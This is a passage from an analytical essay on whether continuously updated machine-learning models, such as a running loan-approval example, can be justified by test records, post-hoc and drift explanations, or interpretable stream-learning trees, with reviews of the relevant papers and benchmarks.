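Other outcomes are never observed because the model's own decisions prevent them. Suppose the layoffs never happened and version 2 resulted from the clerk's mislabelled loans. Borrowers still repay exactly when version 1 would approve them. Of the forty combinations of income and tenure, version 2 approves 20, of which 19 repay. It refuses the other 20, of which nine would have repaid and 11 would not. The lender sees outcomes only for the loans it made, and on those the model looks 95% accurate. Across all forty combinations, its accuracy is (19 + 11) / 40, or 75%.

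To correct this, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its model refuses. If the model refused 400 people and the lender approved 20 of them at random, about nine would repay, which would expose the problem. The lender would lose money on the other eleven and would still have to wait for the loans to mature.

Decisions can distort recorded outcomes as well as hide them. London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A test on past records would confirm this ranking, however many records it used. If a hospital then relied on the ranking to send patients with asthma home, more of them would die, and the model would learn from those deaths at its next update.

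London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that a hospital should use it only for decisions it has been tested on. That restriction would have protected these patients. But a person who could see that the model gave patients with asthma a lower risk would know, before anybody ran a trial, why the restriction mattered.

### Records of versions that no longer exist

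Continuous updating threatens the reliabilist's argument more directly, since the version of the system with the good record has been replaced. Durán partly answers this. He counts maintenance among the things that make an algorithm reliable, and he defines reliability as a tendency to produce true results, which is more than a track record. Any judgment that an algorithm is reliable is also provisional, and persistent failures would overturn it.

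A reliabilist can naturally extend the argument by treating the updating procedure as the reliable process. A prequential record is then evidence about the procedure, which remains in use as the versions it produces are replaced. This agrees with Jenkins and colleagues' advice to validate the updating system, and it is probably the reliabilist's best defence.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of updates. Even if one update in ten harmed some subgroup, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no harm in twenty updates. A model refitted yearly, such as QRISK, would take twenty years to build up even that record. A model with weekly releases would take five months, but if those months included no major drift, such as that caused by layoffs, the record wouldn't show that the testing procedure could handle it.

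Hatherley regards testing as essential, but points out that it does not reduce update opacity. The refused applicant may learn that version 2 is usually right and still not know why the system's answer to her changed. A committed reliabilist can accept this, since reliabilism is only meant to account for justified belief in the output.

### From a reliable model to a good decision

Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would think it safer to give antibiotics immediately, and others to wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The program's record can't show who is right, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors to weigh the result and discuss the options with the family.

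That puts a person between the model and the outcome, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to more accurate decisions. In one experiment, covered in a later section, an update that improved the model made its users perform worse. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma propose treating medical AI as a system made up of the technology and its users. The test should then measure the decisions doctors make with the new version. This meets the objection but makes testing much less attractive for a model that changes often. A computer can run a new version on 10,000 old scans overnight, whereas a trial with doctors takes weeks of their time, and a hospital with monthly updates would need a new trial every month.

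## Can explanations account for a change in behaviour?

A good test record gives the refused applicant some reason to trust version 2, but she can't learn from the record why version 1 would have approved her. Hatherley argues that she can't learn this from post-hoc explanations in their usual form either.

### An explanation of one version

An explainer such as SHAP analyses one version of a model without reference to earlier versions. Its explanation of the applicant's refusal, that income added 8 points and tenure added 1, would be the same if version 1 had never existed. Hatherley concludes that post-hoc explanations may reduce inference opacity but not update opacity.

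Hatherley thinks this matters because users have to act on the answers. Suppose a model gives a doctor a diagnosis for one patient, and she remembers it giving a different diagnosis a month ago for a patient with the same symptoms and history. She has to decide which to believe. The newer answer isn't automatically better, but a tired doctor may well assume it is. To check, she would need to know how the model's reasoning had changed.

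Hatherley also doubts the explanations, because they only approximate what the model does. In one experiment Hatherley cites, explainers produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. In another, people using a model with an explainer sometimes did worse than people using the model alone.

Doctors change their advice too, so the argument might seem to hold machines to a double standard. Hatherley replies that one can ask a doctor why her advice changed, and she could often point to some cause in the circumstances, whereas a minor update can drastically alter a model's answers for reasons that are much harder to find.

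This view gives doctors slightly too much credit. A doctor also gives her reasons after the fact, and they may be rationalisations, which is what Hatherley suspects explainers produce. Her real advantage is that one can question her further, for instance by asking what she would have advised if the patient had been ten years younger. But one can do much the same with a model by changing the age and running it again. One can also run the old version if somebody kept it.

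### Why this now, and that then?

Hatherley proposes using bi-factual explanations, an idea from the explanation researcher Tim Miller. These answer questions that compare two things that both happened, such as why a lender refused a woman in June when in March it had approved a man with the same income and tenure. A counterfactual question instead compares what happened with something that didn't, such as why the lender refused her rather than approving her. Hatherley notes that few researchers have tried to build explainers for bi-factual questions. He also expects bi-factual explanations to be approximate, like other post-hoc explanations, and to give busy people even more to read.

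The lender can explain the change in score by subtracting each feature's old contribution from its new one. Income's contribution rose by 2 points and tenure's fell by 4, so the score dropped by 2. This explanation is exact because the formula is a simple sum. For more complicated models, Hemmat and Fatemi's Delta-Audit subtracts one version's SHAP values from the other's. The claim that post-hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity is therefore too strong, unless it covers only explanations of a single version.

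One can also test which edit was responsible, by making the two changes to the formula separately:

| Weight on income | Weight on tenure | Her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (old) | 1 (old) | 11 | approve |
| 4 (new) | 1 (old) | 13 | approve |
| 3 (old) | 0.2 (new) | 7 | refuse |
| 4 (new) | 0.2 (new) | 9 | refuse |

The lower weight on tenure is enough to get her refused, and the higher weight on income doesn't make up for it. Unlike the SHAP comparison, this result doesn't depend on using an average applicant as the baseline. But swapping weights is informative only because each weight means something by itself. A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody would learn anything from swapping a few of them between versions.

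Real pairs of cases are also rarely identical. Suppose the man approved in March had a tenure of 6 years instead of 5. He scored 12 and she scored 9, a difference of 3 points. If we change the applicant first, the missing year lowers the score by 1 point under version 1 and the update lowers it by 2. If we change the model first, the update lowers the score by 2.8 points and the missing year by only 0.2, because a year is worth less under version 2. Averaging the two orders, as a Shapley value does, assigns 2.4 points to the update and 0.6 to the difference between the applicants. This convention is reasonable, but an applicant complaining about the update could fairly prefer the figure of 2.8.

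None of these calculations explains why tenure lost weight. Hatherley calls this gap training opacity, a term from the philosopher Anders Søgaard for the inability to say how a model's parameters came from its training data. Hatherley classifies update opacity as a kind of inference opacity, so a correct comparison of the two versions ought to be enough. But Hatherley also wants users to be able to tell whether a new answer reflects an improvement or a deterioration. The comparison is not enough for that, because the subtraction gives the same result whether version 2 learned from the layoffs or from the clerk's mislabelled loans.

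### Explaining the change in the data

To find out why training moved the weight, one can start with what changed in the training data. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, turn this into a problem that ordinary explainers can handle:

1. Collect records from before and after the change, and label each with its period.
2. Train a second model to predict the period from the rest of the record.
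3. If the second model can do no better than the overall share of records from each period, it has found no drift.
4. If it can do better, explain that model. Whatever it uses to date a record is something that changed.

The justification is Bayes' theorem:

P(record | period) = P(record) × P(period | record) / P(period).

P(period | record) is the only term on the right that links records to periods, so it contains all the information about the drift. The second model estimates this term.

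Suppose the lender pools equal numbers of records from before and after the layoffs and, unrealistically, knows every applicant's outcome. All forty combinations of income and tenure are equally common in both periods.

| Record | Probability that it comes from before the layoffs |
|---|---|
| Income 2, tenure 5, repaid | 1 |
| Income 2, tenure 5, defaulted | 0 |
| Income 4, tenure 5, repaid | 0.5 |

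Ten of the forty combinations changed their outcome, so the second model can identify with certainty which period a quarter of the records come from. It has to guess the rest, which limits its expected accuracy to 62.5%. A small decision tree could show the lender that the identifiable records mostly belong to people with low incomes and long tenures. Without the outcome column, the second model could do no better than chance, because the same kinds of people applied in both periods.

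A list of important inputs is less useful when the inputs are pictures. Hinder and colleagues imagine a webcam filming red foxes at a zoo, which later replaces them with grey ones. A heat map might highlight the fox, but it wouldn't show whether the fur had changed colour or the foxes had gone. A counterfactual would show the same enclosure with a grey fox in place of the red one. The program clusters the pictures affected by the drift and explains a typical example, or prototype, from each cluster.

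They tried this on a stream of handwritten digits that contained 1, 3 and 4 before the change and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The program correctly ignored the 4s and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. These pairs reflect only resemblance and don't show what replaced what, since no 1 ever turned into a 7. A lender that paired old borrowers with similar new ones could also mistake resemblance for an account of what changed.

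Hinder and colleagues tested seven datasets by altering between one and five inputs partway through a stream of 1,000 records, then checking whether the altered inputs ranked as the most important. Results got worse as they altered more inputs. The hardest alteration was shuffling an input's values among the records, which keeps the same values in that column and breaks only their links with the other inputs. When the second model, which dates the records, was linear and its importance scores were measured in the standard way, they were no better than chance, probably because such a model couldn't learn to tell the periods apart. An explanation of the drift therefore can't be better than the model that dates the records.

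### When the explainer has the same blind spot

Basci, Greco and colleagues express the change as rules in *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*. They trained a neural network to classify photographs of faces as male or female, after removing every man with earrings from the training data. Its accuracy was 98% on ordinary photographs and 89% on photographs of the men they had removed.

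People had already labelled the photographs with 40 attributes, such as beards and lipstick. The program used those labels to extract rules that imitate the network. One rule classified a person with earrings, a beard and no lipstick as not male. A second set of rules, which separated the new photographs from the old ones, also pointed to the earrings. An engineer who read both sets would know what had gone wrong and which photographs to add to the training data.

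However, these rules depend on perfect labels. A company without hand-labelled pictures would have to infer the attributes from the network's internal activity, and Basci and colleagues built two programs that do this. The programs were right about earrings 76% and 83% of the time on ordinary photographs, but both scored zero on the men with earrings, so they missed the one attribute that explained the drift. Basci and colleagues suggest that men's earrings are often too small for the network to register. The programs were also trained on data that included no men with earrings, so they may have learned that men don't wear them.

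### Following the advice instead

Stefanowski describes two further methods, which track how explanations change over time. One, developed with Jacek Karolczak, summarises a group of decision trees with a few prototypes, recomputes them as data arrive, and measures how many there are and how far they have moved. The other, developed with Ignacy Stępka, uses group counterfactuals, in which a group of similar people receive the same advice. It tracks where each group lies and the direction its members would have to move to get a different answer.

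Under version 1, the lender's applicants with an income of 2 and a tenure of 3 need one more year in the job. Written as a direction, with income first and tenure second, that advice is (0, 1). Under version 2 an extra year doesn't help, and they need to earn 10,000 more, so the advice becomes (1, 0). Stefanowski and Stępka compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, as they are here. A group whose advice hadn't changed would score 1, so the lender could see which applicants the update had affected and which input now mattered for them.

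This shows where the model changed, and the before-and-after model shows where the data changed. Stefanowski recommends examining both alongside the model's accuracy. If the advice changes for a group whose data look the same as before, the lender should first consider whether retraining, rather than the economy, caused the change.

### From what changed to what caused it

Often many things change together because one of them drives the others. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sprinkler that a timer turns off in the evening, leaving the street dry. Both the sprinkler and the street change with the time of day, but somebody who wants a wet street would need to turn on the sprinkler. Komnick and colleagues look for such causes by identifying the features one would have to alter to make today's data look like yesterday's.

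Komnick and colleagues add time to the data as one more column. A standard program, the PC algorithm, then infers a diagram of causes and effects by testing which columns are statistically independent of each other. The explanation consists of the columns with an arrow directly from time. The researchers prove that, if the diagram is right, these are the smallest set of features whose behaviour one would have to alter to undo the drift. Altering them also means taking their other causes into account. Rain also turns off this sprinkler, for example, so restoring the afternoon pattern means restoring how the sprinkler responds to rain, not leaving it on in all weathers.

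They tested the method on artificial streams modelled on census and school records, with ten runs for each planted change:

| Planted change | Records | What the method found |
|---|---|---|
| More women work in science and technology | About 48,800 | Occupation, in 9 runs of 10 |
| Inflation raises incomes, capital gains and capital losses | About 48,800 | All three, in 8 runs of 10 |
| Girls join a school support programme | 5,000 | School support and nothing else, in 10 runs of 10 |

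The method never connected time to an unrelated column, even though the PC algorithm did badly on the rest of the diagram. On the original data, without the time column, the algorithm recovered only 19 of the 38 true arrows for the census records and 8 of 26 for the school records. Finding what time acts on seems much easier than finding the other arrows, at least when the change is sudden and strong, as it was in all these streams.

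If the lender ran this method after the layoffs, it should find an arrow from time to repayment, and none from time to income or tenure. That would rule out a change in who applies. But time itself doesn't cause defaults, so the arrow stands for some cause that the lender hasn't recorded. A factory closure and a clerk's errors in entering repayments would produce the same arrow, because the lender sees only the repayments as entered.

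The lender needs more columns in its data. If it recorded each borrower's employer and whether that employer had laid people off, the arrow from time would lead to layoffs, and a second arrow would lead from layoffs to repayment. A column for the clerk who entered each loan would show the other cause. The lender would still have to show that the version changed because of that cause. The best test is still to retrain without the suspect loans.

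### When explanations disagree

Comparisons between versions also depend on the explanation method. In Muschalik and colleagues' artificial loan stream, for example, commission looked important to the forest under the interventional approach but not under the observational one. Even without making an error, two auditors who compared the forest with an earlier version that ignored commission could therefore disagree about whether the update had changed anything important.

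This problem also affects education. *Explainable Learning Analytics* (Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of five explainers for models that predict success in online courses. The explainers agreed on the most important inputs but gave them considerably different scores, and the choice of explainer affected the scores more than the data or the model did. A college that switched explainers might therefore mistake a change in the scores for a change in its students' behaviour.

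Even with a single method, it can be unclear whether a score changed because of the model or because of the world. The importance of tenure to the lender, measured by shuffling, is:

| | Repayment before the layoffs | Repayment after the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0 | 0 |

After the layoffs, version 1 still adds a point for every year of tenure. But it is now wrong about a quarter of applicants whether or not their tenures are shuffled, so tenure's measured importance is zero. A lender that watched only this score would see it fall to zero even though nobody had changed the model. It would also fall to zero if the layoffs never happened and the lender installed version 2.

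Tiukhova and colleagues designed their study to separate such causes. They predicted which first-year students at a Belgian university would pass a course from 16 measures of their activity in the course software, such as how evenly they spread their work over the term. For each pair of successive years and each of eight learning methods, they ranked the measures by SHAP value in four situations:

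1. The old model, tested on the old students.
2. The old model, tested on the new students.
3. The old model's settings, retrained and tested on the new students.
4. A model with freshly tuned settings, trained and tested on the new students.

A change in the ranking between the first two situations comes from the students, because the model is the same, while a change between the second and the third comes from the retraining. Agreement is the share of the eight highest-ranked inputs that stay in the top eight, so if six stay, the score is 0.75. A stricter measure counts only inputs that keep the same position.

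One would expect the rankings to change over the period studied. In the accountancy course, the distributions of 10 of the 16 measures changed significantly between the first year and the second, and 14 changed between the second and the third, when the pandemic disrupted teaching. Earlier research that Tiukhova and colleagues cite found that the strongest predictors persisted from one group of students to the next, while those tied to the course's design became more or less useful as the design changed. A teacher who advises students to start work on Mondays, because that habit ranked high in last year's model, should first check whether the course still sets its exercises on Mondays.

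### Advice that expires

Staying one more year in the job would have been enough under version 1, but it no longer was by the time the applicant had followed that advice. How often this happens depends on the kind of advice. Version 1 refuses 12 of the forty combinations of income and tenure. Suppose the lender tells applicants with these combinations the smallest change that would have been enough, either in years of tenure or in steps of 10,000 in income, and they make it just as version 2 arrives.

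| Advice | Enough under version 1 | Enough under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay longer in the job | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Earn more | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

The three people for whom the advice to earn more fails had an income of 10,000 and were told that 20,000 would be enough. The lender could have added a safety margin by telling them to aim for 30,000, but that would have been unnecessarily hard on them if the update had never come. No margin would have helped people with an income of 20,000 who stayed in their jobs, since even nine years of tenure leave them at 9.8 points under version 2.

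Before an update, the lender can't know which of its advice will still hold afterwards. On the day of the update, it can find out by running the new version on every situation it has told someone to reach. It could then write to the eleven people whose extra years will no longer be enough, before they complete them. This takes almost no computing, but the lender has to keep a record of its advice and may be reluctant to send the letters.

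### A justified change or noise?

Explanations ought to change when the model changes for a good reason, and they ought not to jump about for no reason. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose an index of how predictably an explanation develops. It follows a single number over time, such as the typical SHAP value of tenure each month. A simple forecast F̂ₜ estimates each value Fₜ from the earlier ones. The forecast error, divided by the series' typical spread s, is rₜ = (Fₜ − F̂ₜ)/s, and the index is

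TCI = 1 − average of rₜ² / (τ² + rₜ²),

where the user sets τ lower to make the index more sensitive. A score of 1 means that the explanation was completely predictable.

Suppose the forecast is simply last month's value and τ is 1. Three possible records of tenure's contribution would score as follows:

| Contribution of tenure over ten months | Index |
|---|---|
| 10, 9, 10, 9, 10, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.87 |
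| 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 every month | 1 |

The index separates one lasting change from constant swings, but it doesn't show whether the lasting change was right. The first row could reflect either the layoffs or the clerk's mistake, and the perfect score in the third row might belong to a lender that kept rewarding tenure long after the layoffs had made it worthless.

Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data that alternated between stable and unstable periods. They trained two models on the first quarter of the data and never updated them. Both models separated the two kinds of period almost perfectly, but their explanations were less steady. A statement about how one input influenced the predictions scored 0.58 on the index for a set of decision trees and 0.46 for a neural network. The index also marked some genuine changes in the data as inconsistent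 every time they recurred. Ostrowski and colleagues intend it to show when an explanation shifts, and leave the cause to later analysis. Because the models stayed fixed, the test includes no shifts caused by updates.

To judge such a shift, the lender first needs to know how much its explanations vary when nothing relevant has changed. It could retrain version 2 ten times on the same loans in different orders, since the order alone can change the model. If tenure's contribution ranges from 8 to 11 across the ten models, a fall from 10 to 9 after an update is within the normal variation, but a fall to 1 needs investigating.

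The same exercise might show that the applicant's refusal depended on the order of the training examples. If five of the ten models approve her and five refuse her, no fact about her or the economy explains why this version refused her. An explainer would still produce contributions for income and tenure, and they would correctly describe the version in use. But the lender would mislead her by presenting them as the reason her answer changed.

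### What would settle the dispute

Researchers can't yet measure how well explanations account for updates, because they rarely know what the correct explanation is. Muschalik and colleagues point out that nobody has defined a correct explanation for real streams with hidden drift. Stefanowski complains that even for models that don't change, too few datasets have known correct explanations. The planted changes in the studies by Hinder, Komnick and Basci and their colleagues are a start, but they test explanations of a change in the data, not whether a method can explain why a deployed model gives somebody a different answer after learning from those data.

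A suitable test would introduce known causes of change into the streams a model learns from. One stream could contain layoffs, a second a batch of mislabelled loans, and a third the same loans as before in a new order. In a fourth, the researchers could leave the model unchanged and raise the cut-off. For each stream, they would pick people whose answers changed and use every explanation method to identify the reason. Because they had created the streams, they could rerun each one without the cause they had introduced and confirm that those people's answers reverted.

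If a method consistently identified the right cause, Hatherley's argument would no longer apply to it. If it gave the same account of the layoffs and the mislabelled loans, it would have described the change without explaining it. The test would have to include streams both with and without the clerk's name. When no column distinguishes the two causes, they can leave identical records, and the only correct output is that the cause is unknown. A method that still attributed the change to the layoffs could be right only by chance.

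## Do readable models stay readable and accurate?

A lender with a short rule list can see what an update changed by comparing the old list with the new one, without using an explainer. This works only while the list stays short, and it is worthwhile only if the list is nearly as accurate as the alternatives. As the model keeps learning, the list may grow too long or make too many mistakes.

### A tree that can grow and shrink

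In *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022) tried to keep a model both readable and accurate. They argue that, besides being small, a model should let people find out why it added a test or removed a branch.

The Dynamic Model Tree puts a small linear model in each leaf, whereas a basic Hoeffding tree predicts the leaf's most common outcome. The linear models can save space. To reproduce the decisions of the lender's version 1 for the forty combinations of income and tenure, a basic tree needs at least six tests, because the boundary between approval and refusal slopes and the tree can follow it only in steps. A model tree needs no tests, since a single leaf can hold the whole formula.

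Every node keeps training its own linear model even after the node splits, so the program can compare the current tree with simpler and more complex versions. In the table, L is the total loss on the cases that reached the node.

| Possible change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Split a leaf | L(leaf) − L(left child) − L(right child) |
| Replace an old test | L(all leaves below) − L(new left child) − L(new right child) |
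| Remove a branch | L(all leaves below) − L(the node's own model) |

To avoid reacting to noise, the program makes a change only if

gain ≥ k(new) − k(old) − ln ε,

where k counts the weights in the leaf models after and before the change, and ε sets how cautious the program is. A leaf model for the lender has three weights, one each for income and tenure and a constant. With ε at 10⁻⁷, a split must lower the loss by 6 − 3 + 16.1 = 19.1. If a leaf has a loss of 300 and its two children would have losses of 150 and 110, the gain is 40 and the tree grows. If the two groups later behave alike, the parent's model may predict better than the separate ones, because it learns from both groups' cases. Once its loss is lower by 3 − 6 + 16.1 = 13.1, the tree drops the split.

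The tree needs no separate drift detector, and a log could record how much each edit reduced the loss. But the safety margin also preserves splits that have become useless though harmless. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that the margin weakens their guarantee that the tree keeps the smaller of two equally good versions.

The design was tested on ten real and three simulated tabular datasets, each with about 14,000 to a million cases. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

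| Model | Mean F1 | Mean splits | Mean parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 17.7 | 290 |
| FIMT-DD, an older model tree | 0.74 | 22.2 | 337 |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.70 | 188.5 | 378 |
| Hoeffding tree with naive Bayes leaves | 0.77 | 678.8 | 14,731 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.69 | 47.6 | 103 |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 0.73 | 27.0 | 55 |
| Adaptive random forest, 3 trees | 0.76 | – | – |
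| Leveraging bagging, 3 trees | 0.77 | – | – |

Haug and colleagues conclude that a model can be both accurate and simple. Their evidence is good for comparisons with other single trees but weak for comparisons with ensembles, because each ensemble had only three trees. Even with three trees, leveraging bagging, which trains its trees on differently weighted copies of the cases, scored higher than the model tree on eight of the thirteen datasets. One simulated stream, where the model tree scored 0.84 and the bagged trees 0.72, raises the model tree's average a lot. The true boundary in that stream is a rotating plane, which the model tree's linear leaves can easily represent.

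### Single trees against current competitors

Recent benchmarks use much larger ensembles. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification* (Nowak Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) used 100 trees in each. In its adaptive random forests, Hoeffding trees averaged 684 nodes, although some enormous trees raise that average. That makes about 68,000 nodes per forest, too many for anyone to read. LAST trees averaged only 41 nodes, but in ensembles they beat Hoeffding trees in just 38% of comparisons on real data.

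A newer competitor is the tabular foundation model, a neural network that developers train once on many synthetic tables. To make a prediction, it takes the case as input along with a memory of labelled examples, perhaps the latest thousand. Its weights stay fixed, and it adapts because new examples replace old ones in the memory.

Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, compared these approaches on nine streams:

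| Model | Mean accuracy | Typical time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 69.4% | 0.3 ms |
| Adaptive random forest | 79.1% | 6 ms |
| Streaming random patches, a similar ensemble | 80.3% | 8 ms |
| TabFM, the best foundation model | 86.9% | 167 ms, on a graphics processor |

In 1,000 cases, the single tree makes about 97 more mistakes than the forest and 175 more than TabFM. A lender can wait a sixth of a second for a better answer. But the forest did worse after the first sudden change in one simulated stream. The single tree recovered late, but when the next change came, the forest still hadn't regained even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked.

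Updates to a foundation model's memory are easy to record because each one adds one loan and removes another. It remains unclear how the network uses the thousand loans in its memory. But if the lender suspects that a clerk mislabelled a batch of loans, it can remove them from the memory and run the application again to see whether the decision changes. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas most other models would have to be retrained for the same test.

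The accuracy gap varies a lot between streams. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, tested two kinds of single tree, four ensembles and a foundation model with a managed memory:

| Stream | Possible answers | Better single tree | Best ensemble | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao | 2 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
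| NOAA | 2 | 75.7% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| Posture | 10 | 55.3% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Poker | 10 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| Smart meters | 10 | 61.4% | 71.5% | 90.8% |
| Rialto | 10 | 58.7% | 72.5% | 92.0% |
| Artificial loans | 2 | 76.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% |

The program that generates the artificial loans in the last row uses approval rules that people wrote, so a readable model of each period exists. Noise can't explain why the single trees stayed at 76%, because the ensembles reached 90%. At least part of the problem must be the way these trees learn and revise their tests.

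Some of that may be fixable. A Hoeffding tree checks each leaf repeatedly and splits it the first time the best candidate split passes a statistical test. Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026), in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, point out that the usual bounds hold only for a sample size fixed in advance. With enough checks, a split can therefore pass by chance.

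They replace the bound with a bet. A candidate split makes predictions in the background, and an imaginary gambler with 1 unit of money bets that it will do better than the unsplit leaf. After each case, the gambler's wealth W becomes

W × (1 + βΔ),

where β is the fraction staked and Δ is how much lower the split's loss was. If the split never has any advantage, the chance that W ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often one looks. With α at 0.01, the tree waits until W reaches 100. A split that lowers the loss by 0.2 every time gets there in 49 cases if the gambler always stakes half. The lender could log α as a real limit on the risk of a false split, unlike the δ of a Hoeffding tree.

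On most of 12 streams, the corrected single tree was more accurate than the ordinary one, and on several it was competitive with a forest. But it tended to grow deeper, because one tree had to represent what a forest can divide among many. A forest of corrected trees did best overall, with shallower trees. The correction also makes a single tree's splits more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily make the tree easier to read.

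None of these four benchmarks includes a Dynamic Model Tree, so they don't show how it would do against a hundred trees or a foundation model.

### How trees and rule sets become cluttered

A basic Hoeffding tree never revisits a split and can keep growing indefinitely. In the simulated SEA stream, the right answer depends on whether the sum of two inputs is above a threshold, which changes a few times. In Haug and colleagues' experiment, the basic tree averaged 588 splits on this stream, and the model tree averaged 35. A reader would have trouble seeing that 588 splits approximate a threshold on a sum.

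Old parts also remain after they stop being useful. In the earlier AMRules example, the program needed about 15 cases covered by a rule to detect that the rule had gone wrong. A rule covering one applicant in a thousand would therefore remain for about 15,000 applications after the layoffs made it wrong.

As conditions change, an adaptive rule-based system adds new rules, and some of them overlap with the old ones. If the system averages the outputs of all the rules that apply, a reader has to know which rules overlap to work out its answer. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might overlap, and fifty form 1,225. Doubling the number of rules can therefore make the set much more than twice as hard to check.

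### Two trees that give the same answers

Some edits only rearrange a tree. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have an income of at least 3 and a tenure of at least 1, and refuses everyone else. Two trees can express this:

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Income at least 3? If not, refuse | Tenure at least 1? If not, refuse |
| Second test | Tenure at least 1? If not, refuse | Income at least 3? If not, refuse |
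| Reason for refusing someone with an income of 2 and a tenure of 0 | Income too low | Tenure too short |
| Tenure's share of the importance | 18% | 9% |
| Someone with an income of 2 and an unknown tenure | Refuse | No answer |

The importance shares measure how much each test reduces the Gini index when all forty combinations are equally common. Updating from tree A to tree B would give the applicant a new reason and halve the importance of tenure, even though the lender's policy would be the same. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call such trees predictively equivalent and note that most learning programs choose among them arbitrarily.

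According to *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (2024), the Extremely Fast Decision Tree, a stream learner, may move the tests with the most information gain to the top without becoming more accurate. *Bridging Streaming Continual Learning via In-Context Large Tabular Models* (2025) describes PLASTIC, which deliberately uses such rearrangements.

A program can identify rearrangements that change no decisions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast procedure that compares each path in one tree with the paths in the other that end in a different answer. If any case could follow both paths, the trees differ; otherwise they are equivalent. Tree A's path to approval requires an income of at least 3 and a tenure of at least 1, while each of tree B's paths to refusal requires one of these to be lower, so no applicant can follow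 both. The same is true of refusal in tree A and approval in tree B, so the trees are equivalent. The log entry could then read "rearranged, no decisions changed", and a reviewer could skip it.

*Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* describes a program that would prevent many of these edits. The program changes a node only when the gain in accuracy justifies the change, but it runs more slowly as a result. That seems a good trade-off for a lender that updates its tree once a month.

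### What the number of splits leaves out

In their evaluation standards, Haug and colleagues suggest measuring interpretability by complexity over time, such as the number of splits or parameters. These two counts can rank models differently. In their own results, the Dynamic Model Tree had fewer splits than the Extremely Fast Decision Tree (17.7 against 27.0) but five times as many parameters. On the rotating-plane stream, which has 50 inputs, it averaged 2.2 splits and 80 parameters. A reader might well prefer a few more yes-or-no tests to a sum with fifty terms.

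The split count also may not reflect the change that an applicant cares about. Haug and colleagues count a two-outcome linear leaf as one split, so model trees holding the lender's version 1 and version 2 each have one split. Their structure is identical, even though the update reverses a quarter of the decisions. By contrast, a basic tree would shrink from six tests to one, which a reader would almost certainly notice.

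Haug and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on such counts. Neither they nor the later benchmarks tested whether people understood the trees. A count can show that a forest of 68,000 nodes is too large for a person to read, but it is poor evidence that a tree with 18 splits is easier to follow than one with 27.

### Models that age without updates

Simple models might have a different advantage if they need fewer updates in the first place. Lee and Heffernan (2025), in *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*, tested this with five school years of data, from 2019–20 to 2023–24, from ASSISTments, an online learning platform. They compared four ways of predicting whether a pupil will answer the next exercise correctly:

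- Bayesian knowledge tracing, with forgetting included.
- Performance factors analysis, which uses a pupil's past successes and failures on each skill.
- Deep knowledge tracing.
- Self-attentive knowledge tracing, a neural network that learns which earlier answers to give most weight.

The year with the most data had over 21 times as many problem logs as the year with the least, so Lee and Heffernan drew ten samples from each year. Each sample had 50,000 records, and each record covered one pupil completing one assignment. They trained a model on each sample, then tested it on the other nine from that year and on a sample from every later year. They scored the models by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

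Every model got worse with age. Bayesian knowledge tracing was the most stable, and the self-attentive network declined most steeply. Lee and Heffernan ran two versions of that network, and the performance of the one that received individual exercises as input, instead of the skills being practised, dropped sharply after one year. They also cite a study of programs that detect pupils "gaming" their tutoring software, in which newer detectors had more trouble with later data than older detectors based on decision trees.

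A publisher that can't refit its model every year has a good reason to prefer one that ages slowly, and pupils would then face fewer unexplained changes. But a steeper decline doesn't mean that the complex model ends up worse. A network that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 still predicts better than a simple model that falls from 0.70 to 0.69. (These numbers are invented. Lee and Heffernan present their scores as a graph and stress the declines.)

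The study also can't show that complexity caused the difference. The four models differ in structure and in how they handle unfamiliar material, and a network that takes individual exercises as input may become less accurate simply because teachers assign new exercises. All the data come from one platform and from a period that began with the pandemic. In earlier work that Lee and Heffernan cite, even Bayesian knowledge tracing became less accurate when the pupil population changed suddenly.

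Most importantly, nobody updated these models after training. In Verma and colleagues' benchmark, where all the models could keep learning, the most complex ones were the most accurate, even when the true answers arrived late. The two results are compatible because complex models may gain more from regular maintenance, even if simple ones may be safer to leave alone.

### Pictures, sound and free text

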